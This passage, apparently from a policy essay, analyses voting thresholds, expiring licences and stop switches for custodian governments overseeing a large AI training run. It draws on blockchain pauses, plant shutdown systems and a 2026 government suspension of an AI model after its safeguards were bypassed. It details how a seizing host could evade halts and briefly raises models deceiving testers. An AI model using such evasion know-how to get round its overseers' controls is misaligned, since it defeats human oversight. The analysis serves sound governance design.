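- Triggering the shutdown would take 150,000 MKR at $1,500 each, or $225 million.
- The attacker could borrow and sell another 110,000 MKR.
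- If the price fell from $1,500 to $75, the attacker would gain $1,425 on each borrowed token, or $156.75 million in all.
- The attack would therefore lose $68.25 million.

At the old threshold of 100,000, the same assumptions give a profit of $6.75 million, so the increase made the attack unprofitable.

It also made the shutdown harder to use for its intended purpose. *G&R #163 Snippet*, the notes of a MakerDAO call in October 2021, records the concern that a high threshold would prevent holders from acting quickly enough. One participant, LongForWisdom, thought 150,000 might be a bit too high. The 2022 analysis added that holders who learned of a real emergency would probably do better to sell their MKR than to destroy it, and that an attacker backed by a government might not care about the cost. It suggested that the community consider disabling the shutdown.

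In November 2024, a package of changes, MakerDAO's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024), raised the threshold from 300,000 to 500,000 without giving a reason. According to the 2022 analysis, 150,000 was more than 15% of the supply. On that basis, 500,000 was more than half, so a minority could no longer trigger the shutdown.

Six months later, MakerDAO's *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025) disabled the shutdown by setting its threshold to infinity. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* confirms that the new code turned the shutdown off but does not assess the economic consequences. Sky now has other safeguards, such as emergency actions that skip the usual waiting period and a tool for cancelling decisions that have not yet taken effect. But these depend on the governing token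 holders, so they give a minority little protection against a malicious majority.

White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that somebody spent $20,200 in 2026 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that was closing down. The buyer won a vote and took control of two applications containing $9.5 million. Neutron stopped soon afterwards, and the operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, halted their whole network for about a day. The attacker got away with $1.8 million.

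Cosmos Hub can add new transactions only when operators with more than two thirds of the voting weight sign them. Operators with a third of the weight can therefore stop it by not signing, just as custodians could stop a training run by refusing to renew its licence.

### Forty-six minutes at KelpDAO

The theft from KelpDAO in April 2026 shows how a quick pause works in an emergency. Customers deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, with KelpDAO to earn a return, and KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH that represents the deposited ether. Customers can move rsETH between blockchains through a bridge, which releases tokens on one chain when the same number are removed from another.

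According to BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026), the bridge relied on a single outside verifier to confirm these transfers. Attackers, probably from North Korea's Lazarus Group, fed the verifier false data, and it approved a transfer that had never happened. Galaxy puts the theft at 17:35 UTC on Saturday 18 April. One transaction released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $290 million.

KelpDAO's emergency council froze its main contracts 46 minutes later and blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). BlockSec reports that the pause protected another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million.

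But the attackers had already begun turning their tokens into other assets. They deposited most of the stolen rsETH as collateral with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed about $200 million in ether. Aave's emergency guardian froze the markets for rsETH. On 20 April, Aave also froze lending in ether on five blockchains, including three where the attackers had not been active. These markets held about $6.7 billion, much of it from people who had never used rsETH.

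Arbitrum, another network that runs on top of Ethereum, went further. About 58 hours after the theft, its Security Council moved 30,766 ether held by the attackers, worth $71 million, to an address where nobody could spend it. To do this without the attackers' signature, the council rewrote one of the network's contracts and then restored it. Although this small council could freeze the money, only a vote under Arbitrum's governance rules can release it.

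Reopening took much longer. Aave reopened its main ether market on 21 April with restrictions, but five other ether markets were still frozen the next day because Aave had to assess the risk in each one separately. Compound had also frozen some markets, and KPK's *rsETH Exploit* (2026) reports that one was working again by 27 April.

KelpDAO could not safely reopen until somebody had replaced the missing tokens. The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations* describes the May plan. Aave's and KelpDAO's recovery funds would return 117,132 rsETH over two weeks, and KelpDAO would allow withdrawals about a day after the first instalment. Reopening therefore depended on both organisations and on the signatures needed to unpause the contracts.

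Lido's *Kelp Incident Review* reports that an investment product called EarnETH was shut for 27 days. Its customers lost nothing in the end, but Lido's governing organisation spent about 2,644 ether on the recovery, most of it to help replace the missing backing. Much of the delay came from repairing the damage, so an easier vote to resume would not have shortened it greatly. If custodians halted a training run over a serious fault, the repair would probably also take them longer than the vote.

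### Pauses that came too late

Rekt's *KelpDao* criticizes KelpDAO for pausing only "after the vault was empty". This accurately describes the first theft, but no council could have stopped a single transaction that nobody expected. The criticism also leaves out the later attempts that the pause blocked. A 46-minute delay would matter far less in a weeks-long training run, although a thief copying the model's weights might finish in that time.

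The exchange Balancer had a different problem, because its power to pause its older pools had expired before it was attacked. On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error in its code to take more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Rekt's *Balancer* reports that automatic emergency controls responded within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later Balancer had frozen every newer pool it could. FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after 120 million Balancer hack* (2025) quotes Balancer's explanation that many pools "were outside the pause window".

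If the power to pause expires, customers do not have to trust its holders forever. But expiry relies on old code being safe, and Balancer's code had contained the flaw for years. The power to halt a training run should last at least as long as the run, including any extensions.

### A freeze that lapses unless others confirm it

ZKsync links its two freezes so that a few members can halt the system for a short time, but the halt ends automatically unless many more members confirm it. None of the AI proposals includes this arrangement. By contrast, a single vote in the 1961 Minuteman design took effect after a set time if nobody objected.

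Suppose any one of nine custodians can halt a training run for three days, but six must agree to extend the halt. A custodian acting in bad faith, or a thief with a custodian's key, can then waste only three days, provided they cannot immediately halt the run again. The United States might be more willing to give each of eight other governments this power than the power to stop the run indefinitely.

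But the time limit also restricts well-founded halts. If the other custodians can't meet within three days, or need longer to study the evidence, the run restarts even though nobody has established that it is safe. Anyone who wants it to continue only needs to delay them. After three days, it takes six custodians to keep the run stopped, so four can let it restart by doing nothing. A simple majority rule would require five for either, so in the longer term this rule makes continuing easier than halting.

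That may suit a financial network, where a long freeze locks up everyone's money, but it is harder to justify if the main danger is a model that should never have finished training.

One solution is to combine the short halt with a licence that expires within the same three days and needs six signatures to renew. The worried custodian would stop the run at once, and the others would then decide whether to sign the next licence. If four refused or could not be reached, the chips would stay off, whereas the short halt alone would end after three days. One custodian acting alone could still cause only a short interruption.

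The custodians would also need to choose a realistic time limit. Twelve hours may be enough for eight security companies that have promised to respond within six hours. Governments may need longer because they would have to consult their own experts, and the Security Council allowed thirty days for its decision on Iran. A drill before the training run would show how quickly six governments could examine a warning and sign.

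### No building to seize

Blockchain councils have two advantages that the custodians of a training run would lack. The first is that some emergencies leave clear evidence. BlockSec points out that after the KelpDAO theft, Ethereum's records showed a transfer numbered 308 from a blockchain that had sent only 307. Anyone could check this within minutes, much as missile crews can check a launch code. Custodians would have no such quick check when judging an AI model, and might still disagree when their time ran out.

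The second is enforcement. When enough ZKsync members sign a freeze, the contracts on Ethereum stop for everyone, and a company that disagrees can't keep its own copy running, because the other computers would reject its transactions. This protection is only as strong as the rules for changing the contracts. BlockSec notes that Arbitrum's council could in principle use the same method to move anybody's money, and that only the network's governance norms prevent it. But no member of these councils owns the building the network runs in, so none could act as a seizing host.

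## What false halts and slow restarts cost in availability

Nobody has run AI training under an asymmetric rule, so there is no data on how often custodians would stop it by mistake. The closest experience comes from automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants and on oil platforms, which close valves or cut power when sensors detect dangerous pressure or temperature. The engineers who design these systems routinely calculate how often one will miss an emergency and how often it will stop production for no reason.

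### How plants choose a voting rule

A sensor can miss a real emergency or raise a false alarm, so plants install several sensors and let them vote. Under one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can shut the plant down, while under two-out-of-two voting both must agree. Under two-out-of-three voting, any two of three sensors can shut it down. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists all three among the most common arrangements in industry.

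In the standard approximations, λ is the rate at which a sensor develops hidden faults that would make it miss an emergency, and τ is the time between the tests that reveal them. Each sensor raises false alarms at rate s and takes time r to repair. The formulas for missed emergencies come from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, and those for false shutdowns come from Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020). The examples assume that each sensor has a 1% chance of developing a hidden fault between yearly tests, raises one false alarm a decade and takes a day to repair.

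| Voting rule | Chance of missing an emergency | Example | False shutdowns per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | (λτ)²/3 | 1 in 30,000 | 2s | One every 5 years |
| Two out of two | λτ | 1 in 100 | 2s²r | One every 18,000 years |
| Two out of three | (λτ)² | 1 in 10,000 | 6s²r | One every 6,000 years |

One-out-of-two voting rarely misses an emergency, because both sensors would have to be faulty at once, but either sensor can cause a false shutdown. Two-out-of-two voting almost never stops the plant by mistake, because a second false alarm would have to begin while the first sensor was still awaiting repair, but one faulty sensor can block a shutdown.

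Many plants use two-out-of-three voting because it tolerates one failure of either kind. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an engineering textbook, explains that the other two units work as a one-out-of-two system if one unit is stuck voting for a shutdown, and as a two-out-of-two system if it is stuck voting against.

False shutdowns can also make a plant less safe. Ye points out that staff can make mistakes while restarting, and that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) adds that stopping stresses equipment.

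The refusal arithmetic for expiring licences also applies to false shutdowns. If any M of N sensors can trigger a shutdown, at least N − M + 1 must stay quiet to prevent a false one. Ye found that an industry report, whose formulas the oil company Saudi Aramco uses, miscalculates false shutdowns for two-out-of-four voting because it omits this conversion.

### Nine custodians who sometimes make mistakes

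Suppose each of nine custodians has a 1% chance of wrongly wanting to halt the training run in a month when it is safe, and a 50% chance of missing a real danger. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. A false halt then occurs when at least h custodians wrongly want to halt, and a missed halt occurs when fewer than h notice the danger.

| Halt threshold (h) | Chance of a false halt in a safe month | Chance of missing a real danger |
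|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.65% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 9% |
| 4 | 1 in 830,000 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 in 80 million | 50% |

With h = 1, the chance that all nine correctly stay quiet is 0.99⁹, or 91.35%, so the chance of a false halt is 8.65%. The chance that all nine miss a real danger is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%.

The custodians would therefore have a false halt about once a year if halting took one vote, once every 24 years if it took two, and once every thousand years if it took three. On these figures, the symmetric five-of-nine rule is a poor choice, because raising the threshold from three to five would eliminate false halts that are already very rare while making the custodians more than five times as likely to miss a real danger.

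A custodian who misses a danger one month might notice it the next. If the custodians judged the run afresh each month and used a threshold of three, they would miss the same danger twice less than 1% of the time. But custodians who have already judged a run safe may repeat their mistake, and some dangers will cause harm before the next review.

### Shared reports and shared politics

The very small numbers in the table depend on failures being independent. Engineers face the same problem with sensors, because one bad batch of parts or one careless technician can disable several at once. They often assume that a fixed fraction of each sensor's failures, perhaps a tenth, has causes that affect every sensor. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of two-out-of-three voting, these shared causes account for about 87% of the system's chance of missing an emergency.

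Custodians who rely on the same safety report could share errors too, and five allies who always vote together act as one voter with five votes. The next table compares these cases with full independence. The middle column shows the case where a tenth of each custodian's errors are shared by all nine.

| Halt threshold | Independent: false / missed | A tenth of errors shared: false / missed | Five always vote together: false / missed |
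|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.65% / 0.2% | 7.9% / 5% | 4.9% / 3% |
| 3 | 0.008% / 9% | 0.11% / 11% | 1.0% / 34% |
| 5 | 0.000001% / 50% | 0.10% / 46% | 1.0% / 50% |

When custodians make the same errors, a five-vote rule produces a false halt about once every 80 years instead of once every few million years. That is hardly better than a three-vote rule, because a report that wrongly alarms everyone will produce five votes as easily as three. A voting bloc makes both rules worse. Under the three-vote rule, the custodians would miss a third of real dangers, because when the bloc misses a danger, three of the other four custodians must notice it.

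A misleading report might fool only some of the custodians. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of notes from the Norwegian university NTNU, describes a correction for this kind of partial failure. It starts with the rate at which a shared cause disables both of two sensors and adjusts that rate for larger groups. For six sensors, any one of which can trigger a shutdown, the correction multiplies the rate by 0.15, because a single cause seldom disables all six. If five of the six must agree, it multiplies the rate by 4.5, because losing any two blocks the shutdown. A low halt threshold similarly benefits from variety among the custodians. A government with its own evaluators may notice what the shared report missed, and under a one-vote rule it could then halt training alone.

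These fractions are guesses when applied to custodians, and there is little evidence even for machines. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* notes that few industries other than nuclear power have systematically studied shared failures in the field.

Custodians might also stay quiet because each expects another to act. Perez describes a man who fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any one of them could have stopped the escalator, so the halt threshold was one. If nine governments each leave the decision to the others, a one-vote rule could miss far more than 0.2% of dangers.

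These figures include only honest mistakes, so a government that halted the run to win a concession on another issue would add to the false halts.

### How long it takes to resume

The cost of a false halt depends on how long it lasts. Suppose each of n custodians causes false halts at the same average rate, any one of them can halt the run, and each halt lasts for the same restart time. The average stretch of training between halts is then 1/(n × rate), and dividing it by the whole cycle, including the halt, gives:

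availability = 1/(1 + n × rate × restart time).

With nine custodians who each cause one false halt per decade, the run has 0.9 false halts a year. If restarting takes thirty days, availability is about 93%, a loss of 25 days a year. If restarting takes one day, availability is 99.75%, a loss of less than a day a year.

The number of signatures needed to resume can account for much of this difference. Suppose each of the nine custodians takes ten days on average to investigate and sign, and their waiting times follow the random pattern that engineers assume for equipment failures. The first signature takes 10/9 days on average, the second another 10/8, and so on. Five signatures would take about 7.5 days, six would take 10, and all nine would take 28, because training couldn't resume until the slowest custodian signed. Availability would be 98.2% with five, 97.6% with six and 93.5% with nine.

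A one-vote halt therefore causes fairly little downtime if the custodians can resume quickly, and most of the downtime comes from getting the agreement needed to restart. Requiring six signatures instead of five adds little downtime, but requiring all nine adds a lot, even if everyone eventually agrees.

The custodians could also reduce the lost time by making the run harder to halt. On the earlier figures, requiring two votes would eliminate about 96% of false halts but raise the chance of missing a real danger from 0.2% to 2%. Faster restarts avoid that trade-off, provided the custodians don't rush a decision after a justified halt. Letting a halt lapse unless others confirm it also limits the lost time, but carries a similar risk.

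The losses would also be uneven, which averages don't show. A three-month training run would have about an 80% chance of avoiding false halts. If restarting took thirty days, most of the other 20% of runs would finish a month late.

### Missed renewals

An expiring licence can stop a training run even when nobody objects to the run. Industrial plants have a similar problem because most of their shutdown systems stop the process if they lose power. According to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, this design makes untimely stops more likely.

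Suppose each custodian has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign a renewal on time, perhaps because a connection breaks or an official is ill. Under a nine-of-nine rule, each renewal fails with probability 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9%. With monthly licences, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10%. With daily licences, it is 96%, and the run would stop about three times a year on average.

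Requiring eight signatures instead of nine cuts the yearly chance of a failure with daily licences from 96% to 1.3%. Requiring six cuts it to about one in 22 million, although an internet outage that cut off several governments together would be much more likely. This lower risk is the main advantage of a six-of-nine licence with separate stop switches over a nine-of-nine licence. Letting a majority extend an expired licence would also help, but it would remove the single custodian's veto.

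Availability also depends on how the system treats late signatures. If the run restarts as soon as the missing signature arrives, three one-hour stoppages a year are negligible. If each missed renewal triggers a thirty-day restart procedure, availability falls to about 79%. The chips can't distinguish a refusal from a forgotten signature, but a custodian who forgot can resolve the ambiguity by signing late.

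The custodians could also renew early, signing a new week-long licence every day, so that the run would stop only after seven missed renewals in a row. However, a custodian who had no stop switch and wanted to halt the run by refusing to sign would have to wait up to a week.

### Interruptions in real training runs

Large training runs already stop and restart often for reasons unrelated to governance. Engineers measure how much time goes to training with the effective training time ratio, which *LayerCheck* (2026) defines as training time divided by the total time spent on training, saving copies of the model and recovering from failures. This ratio is similar to availability, except that the stops are caused by machine failures rather than votes.

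*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, achieved a ratio of 97% in a three-month run on 9,600 chips. One of its smaller runs, on 1,000 chips, started 28 times in ten days. Engineers caused some of those interruptions deliberately, to change the training method. Manual restarts of this kind made up 17% of incidents across all the company's training jobs over three months.

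The losses grow with the number of chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training with about 32,000 chips. At 100,000 chips, they estimate that a failure would occur every 18 minutes and recovery would take up to 10, leaving eight minutes for training, or 44%. Their solution raises effective training time to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so the other groups can continue when one fails. *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes another way to recover quickly, models training as alternating periods of work and disruption, much as the formula for false halts does.

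False halts look manageable compared with these losses if restarts are quick. ByteDance's 3% loss would amount to eleven days over a year. False halts under a one-vote rule would add less than a day if restarting took a day, but 25 days if it took thirty.

The technical part of restarting is fast. Meta's system normally saves a permanent copy of the model every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a sudden halt would lose at most about half an hour of work. A planned halt could save the model first and lose almost nothing. Wan and colleagues found a way to save it after every step while slowing training by less than 1%. With up to ten minutes for recovery, a custodian's halt would set training back less than an hour if everyone immediately agreed to resume. Investigation, repairs and voting would take up almost all of a thirty-day halt.

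Investigations can be slow even without political disagreement. Salpekar and colleagues describe errors in which a faulty machine silently produced wrong numbers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. Determining whether a model had learned to deceive its testers would be harder for custodians, so a one-day restart may be realistic only for obvious false alarms.

If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips waste $4.8 million a day, or $144 million in thirty days. MacAskill's trillion-dollar project would lose about $550 million each idle day if all the money went on machines that lasted five years. But halting one training run need not leave the chips idle, because the custodians could let them run finished models or safety tests. The harm from delay would be harder to avoid, especially if a rival outside the project is catching up.

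### A halt that took hours and a restart that took weeks

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 halted deployment, not training, but it is a rare real-world example of how quickly a government can stop an advanced AI system and how long it can take to return.

Amazon had told US officials that its researchers could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

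Restoring access took about ninety times as long and happened in stages. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

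Whether this was a false halt is still disputed. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the order seemed out of proportion to it. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and Axios quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". Two well-informed parties disagreed about whether the same evidence justified the halt, and custodians probably would too.

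The restart took more than two weeks even though only one government had to agree to it. The filter Anthropic added blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests, so the halt left a lasting drawback after access returned. If a training run were halted for 18 days once every year, it would be available about 95% of the time, before counting any delay from collecting six signatures.

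A common standard of evidence might have shortened the argument. Anthropic is now working with other companies on a scale for rating how serious such a bypass is. Ratings would depend on how much new ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Custodians could base their tests for halting and restarting on a similar scale of warning signs.

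### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want a good outcome, but each makes some error in estimating whether the action will help. Since only one has to act, the member with the most favourable estimate decides, and that estimate may well be the most mistaken. The group therefore acts too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

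When any one custodian can halt a training run, the most pessimistic custodian decides whether it continues. Suppose continuing is worth one unit, and each custodian's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single custodian would wrongly consider the run harmful 16% of the time, but at least one of nine would do so 79% of the time.

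However, the curse is strongest when the decision is close. If continuing is worth two units instead of one, the chance of an objection from at least one of the nine falls from 79% to 19%. Many of the false halts would therefore interrupt runs that were only slightly better than stopping, where a halt loses the least value.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which members give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks. Members can share their evidence, follow a vote, or each demand stronger grounds before acting alone. The earlier example of nine custodians shows why. Each custodian is fifty times as likely to vote for a halt in a dangerous month as in a safe one, but about half as likely to vote against. One vote for a halt and eight against therefore multiply the odds of danger by 50 × 0.505⁸, or about 0.2. If the chance of danger starts at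 1%, a lone vote to halt reduces it to 0.2%. Two votes raise it to about 17%, and three to 95%.

A custodian who finds that the other eight disagree should therefore usually doubt its own judgement. The main exception is when it knows something they don't, such as the result of a test that only its own evaluators have run. It should then show the others the evidence if it can. But the calculation assumes that the eight checked properly, and their silence is much weaker evidence if they were waiting for someone else to act.

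Repeated false halts could also bear out Critch and Krueger's worry that a shared system may not be worth sharing. Members might leave to build their own, much as the plant operators bypass an unreliable shutdown system. The custodians would then oversee a very safe joint project that nobody used, while dangerous training continued elsewhere. A false halt therefore does more harm than the lost running time if it makes members less willing to stay.

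### How much worse a missed halt must be

The usual reply to these objections is the original argument for an asymmetric rule, which is that a false halt is recoverable but a missed halt may not be. This argument supports a low threshold for halting more strongly the worse a missed halt is than a false one, and the more often real dangers arise.

Let d be the chance of a real danger in a given month and R the harm of a missed halt divided by the harm of a false one. If F and M are the chances of false and missed halts at a given threshold, the expected harm per month is:

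(1 − d) × F + d × R × M.

The best threshold is the one that makes this as small as possible. With the independent error rates used above, the results are:

| Best halt threshold | R if danger arises in 1 month in 100 | R if danger arises in 1 month in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 470 | More than 4,700 |
| 2 | 4.7 to 470 | 48 to 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 4.7 | 0.5 to 48 |
| 4 | 0.0005 to 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.5 |
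| 5 | Less than 0.0005 | Less than 0.005 |

The five-vote rule is best only if a false halt is hundreds or thousands of times worse than a missed halt, which hardly anyone believes about advanced AI. The one-vote rule also needs a strong assumption. If danger arises in one month in a hundred, that rule is best only if missing the danger is more than 470 times as bad as a false halt. For less extreme ratios, requiring two or three votes is better, much as plant operators often prefer to require two sensors out of three rather than one out of two.

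If a tenth of errors are shared, the boundary between one vote and two rises to about 650. If five custodians always vote together, it falls to about 30. Requiring a second vote then does less to prevent false halts, because the bloc can supply it, and makes the custodians much more likely to miss a danger when the bloc is wrong. When a bloc dominates the group, this is a reason to let a single custodian outside it stop the run.

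The harm of a false halt also depends on how long a restart takes, so the harder an asymmetric rule makes it to resume a run, the weaker the case for letting a single government stop it. Suppose the custodians consider a missed danger as bad as losing ten years of training, and expect a real danger in one month in a hundred. If restarting takes thirty days, a missed danger is about 120 times as bad as a false halt, and the best threshold for halting is two governments. If restarting takes one day, the ratio is 3,650, and the best threshold is one.

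## Whether a host that seizes the machines can keep training

The figures for false and missed halts depend on the machines stopping when enough custodians want them to. A host that seizes the machines would try to prevent that, so that it could continue the run against the wishes of some or all of the other eight custodians. It would have the building, the power supply, the network, the staff and its own key. For comparison, assume that half of the machines are on the host's soil, as half would be in the United States under MacAskill's plan.

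Inspections and the fear of retaliation may deter secret cheating, but a government that sends soldiers into a data centre has already accepted that everyone will know. Whether the host can keep training then depends on what it still needs from other governments and how long it can manage without those things.

### Keeping a stop order out

A stop order might take five votes under a symmetric rule or one under an asymmetric rule. Either way, it must reach machines on a network that the host controls, and the host can disconnect the network or tell its staff to ignore the order, no matter how many parties signed it.

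The threshold for ordering a halt matters only before the host has full control. If soldiers needed two hours to secure the site, one custodian acting alone could send the halt order within minutes, while five governments would probably still be consulting their experts. But a host that planned the seizure would cut the site's network connection first.

A power switch outside the building has a similar weakness, because on-site generators and batteries can keep the machines running. The switch would be more useful with Petrie's chips, which need new signatures after even a brief loss of power.

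### Counting the signatures the host still needs

With an expiring licence, blocking messages does not help the host, because it needs signatures from outside. Its own key provides the first signature. It needs four more under a five-of-nine rule, five more under six-of-nine and eight more under nine-of-nine. An asymmetric licence therefore resists seizure better than a symmetric one, because each extra signature must come from another government.

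The extra protection has a price. Under a rule that requires c of n signatures, an attacker with c − 1 keys is still one short. Legitimate training can continue while n − c custodians are absent or hostile, because c remain to sign. Adding the two margins gives:

(c − 1) + (n − c) = n − 1.

For nine custodians, the total is always eight:

| Signatures required (c) | Captured keys the rule can withstand (c − 1) | Absent or hostile custodians it can withstand (n − c) |
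|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |

Captured keys include the host's own, any it has stolen, and those of governments that sign willingly or under pressure. The chips can't distinguish among these keys.

Changing c alone cannot improve both margins, but adding custodians can. A seven-of-eleven rule withstands six captured keys and four absences, compared with five and three under six-of-nine. However, each new custodian gives the host another government to pressure and another key to steal.

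How much requiring an extra signature helps depends on which governments are allied with the host. If each of the other eight governments had an independent 10% chance of signing for the host, the host would get the four signatures it needs under a five-of-nine rule about once in 200 attempts, and the five it needs under a six-of-nine rule about once in 2,300.

Governments are not independent, however, and five of MacAskill's nine founders belong to the Five Eyes. If the United States were the host, and there was a 10% chance that the other four members would all go along with it and a 90% chance that none would, it would have a 10% chance of success under five-of-nine. Under six-of-nine it would also need at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If each of these independently had a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance of success would fall to 3.4%. Under seven-of-nine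 it would need two of them, and the chance would be 0.5%. The continue threshold should therefore be larger than any bloc to which a possible host belongs.

### Training on the last licence

The host can keep training without new signatures until the current licence expires. The most training it can do, measured in full-cluster days (the work all the project's machines do in one day), is its share of the machines multiplied by the days left on the licence. Because the host can choose when to act, it is safest to assume that the licence has just been issued.

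| Length of licence | Full-cluster days with half of the machines | Full-cluster days with a ninth of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Three months (90 days) | 45 | 10 |
| Thirty days | 15 | 3.3 |
| One day | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A three-month licence hardly protects the second half of a training run that needs 90 full-cluster days. A host that seized half of the machines at the midpoint, just after a renewal, could finish the model on the day the licence expired. With thirty-day licences, it could finish only if no more than 15 full-cluster days of work remained, and with daily licences, only if no more than half a full-cluster day remained.

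Licence length can therefore matter more than the threshold. A unanimous rule with three-month licences lets a host without allies do up to ninety times as much training as a five-of-nine rule with daily licences. Daily licences fail more often when custodians miss a renewal, but under a six-of-nine rule very little running time is lost.

Renewing early makes the problem worse. If the custodians sign a new week-long licence every day to protect against missed renewals, the host always has six to seven days left on the current licence. With half of the machines, it could do about as much training in that time as the full cluster does in three days.

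Because Petrie's chips use up no allowance while idle, a host could also pause training during a diplomatic crisis and use the remaining allowance later, as long as it kept the chips switched on. An expiry date that the chip checks against its own clock would prevent this.

Hardware failures would slow the host's training run but not stop it. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 chips, which implies about 40 a day in half of such a cluster. If each failure forced an eight-chip server to restart, between a sixth and a fifth of the host's chips would have lost their allowance after thirty days.

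### One objector against six signatures

The mixed rule lets any one custodian halt the run but requires six signatures to renew the licence. A host with four or fewer allies has at most five signatures, so the chips stop when the licence expires, even if no one has ordered a halt. With five allies, the host has the six signatures it needs to renew, and it can ignore halt orders from the other three custodians.

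A lone objector's halt binds the host only if other custodians honour it or the hardware records it. Custodians who honoured the halt would refuse to sign while it was in force, but the host's allies have already decided to sign. A recorded halt would make the chips reject new licences until six custodians voted to resume, and the host and its five allies could pass that vote themselves.

The separate power to halt adds nothing against a host with five allies. Raising the threshold for resuming to eight would not solve this, because the host could keep the halt from reaching the chips. To rule out a blocked objection, a chip would need recent proof from every custodian that they had not objected. That would amount to a nine-of-nine licence, which is vulnerable to absence and blackmail.

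Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, similarly argue about automated systems in general that a veto blocks an action only along the route it governs, and that the action may still happen by another route. A custodian's stop switch depends on operators who obey it, and a host that seizes the machines replaces those operators.

The lone halt is still useful in less extreme cases. It can immediately stop the machines outside the host's territory and alert governments that have not yet decided whether to sign. If two of the host's five expected allies hesitate, the host is two signatures short, and the licence, rather than the halt, stops the chips.

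### When the power to halt helps the host

A low halt threshold can even strengthen the host. Under the mixed rule, the host is also a custodian with its own stop switch. It could order a halt and ignore the order at home, so its half of the machines would keep running while operators in the other countries obeyed and stopped the other half. Under a symmetric five-vote stop order, it would need four allies to do this.

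Requiring every approver to sign a licence creates a similar danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers an approver that has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable everyone else's chips while its own keep running. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could concentrate power in one state and provoke others into drastic action to prevent it. Even the possibility might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

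The next table compares the rules on both dangers. An ally is another custodian that signs, votes or refuses together with the host.

| Rule | Allies the host needs to keep training after the current licence | Allies the host needs to stop everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order, five votes | None (no licence) | 4 |
| Stop order, one vote | None (no licence) | None |
| Five-of-nine licence | 4 | 4 |
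| Six-of-nine licence | 5 | 3 |
| Nine-of-nine licence | 8 | None |
| Six-of-nine licence with a one-vote stop order | 5 | None |

For the pure licences, the threat in the last column is real only if the host has altered its own chips to run without a licence, because otherwise a lapse stops its machines too. But a host that has done this no longer needs the allies in the middle column, so the high threshold now restrains only its rivals.

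The numbers in the two licence columns again add up to eight, so each extra signature required makes it harder for the host to renew its own licence and easier for it to block everyone else's. A six-of-nine licence is a reasonable compromise. The host would need five allies to renew and three to block, and the other eight could keep their own machines running with two signatures to spare.

The custodians would need a separate licence for each site to restart the others without the host, because a general licence would also restart the host's chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss licences for individual devices as a way to deny permission to chips that a government claims to have lost. The custodians could deny permission to a seized building in the same way. They might still decide to halt everything, but they would have a choice, and the host would not gain a lead just because they had obeyed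 the rules.

The treaty could also suspend the host's stop switch after a seizure. But a majority could misuse the power to declare a seizure to keep a host with an honest objection from halting training. Requiring six of the other eight governments to agree would reduce that risk. Operators abroad could also treat the host's halt order as temporary until those governments had met.

### Spare keys

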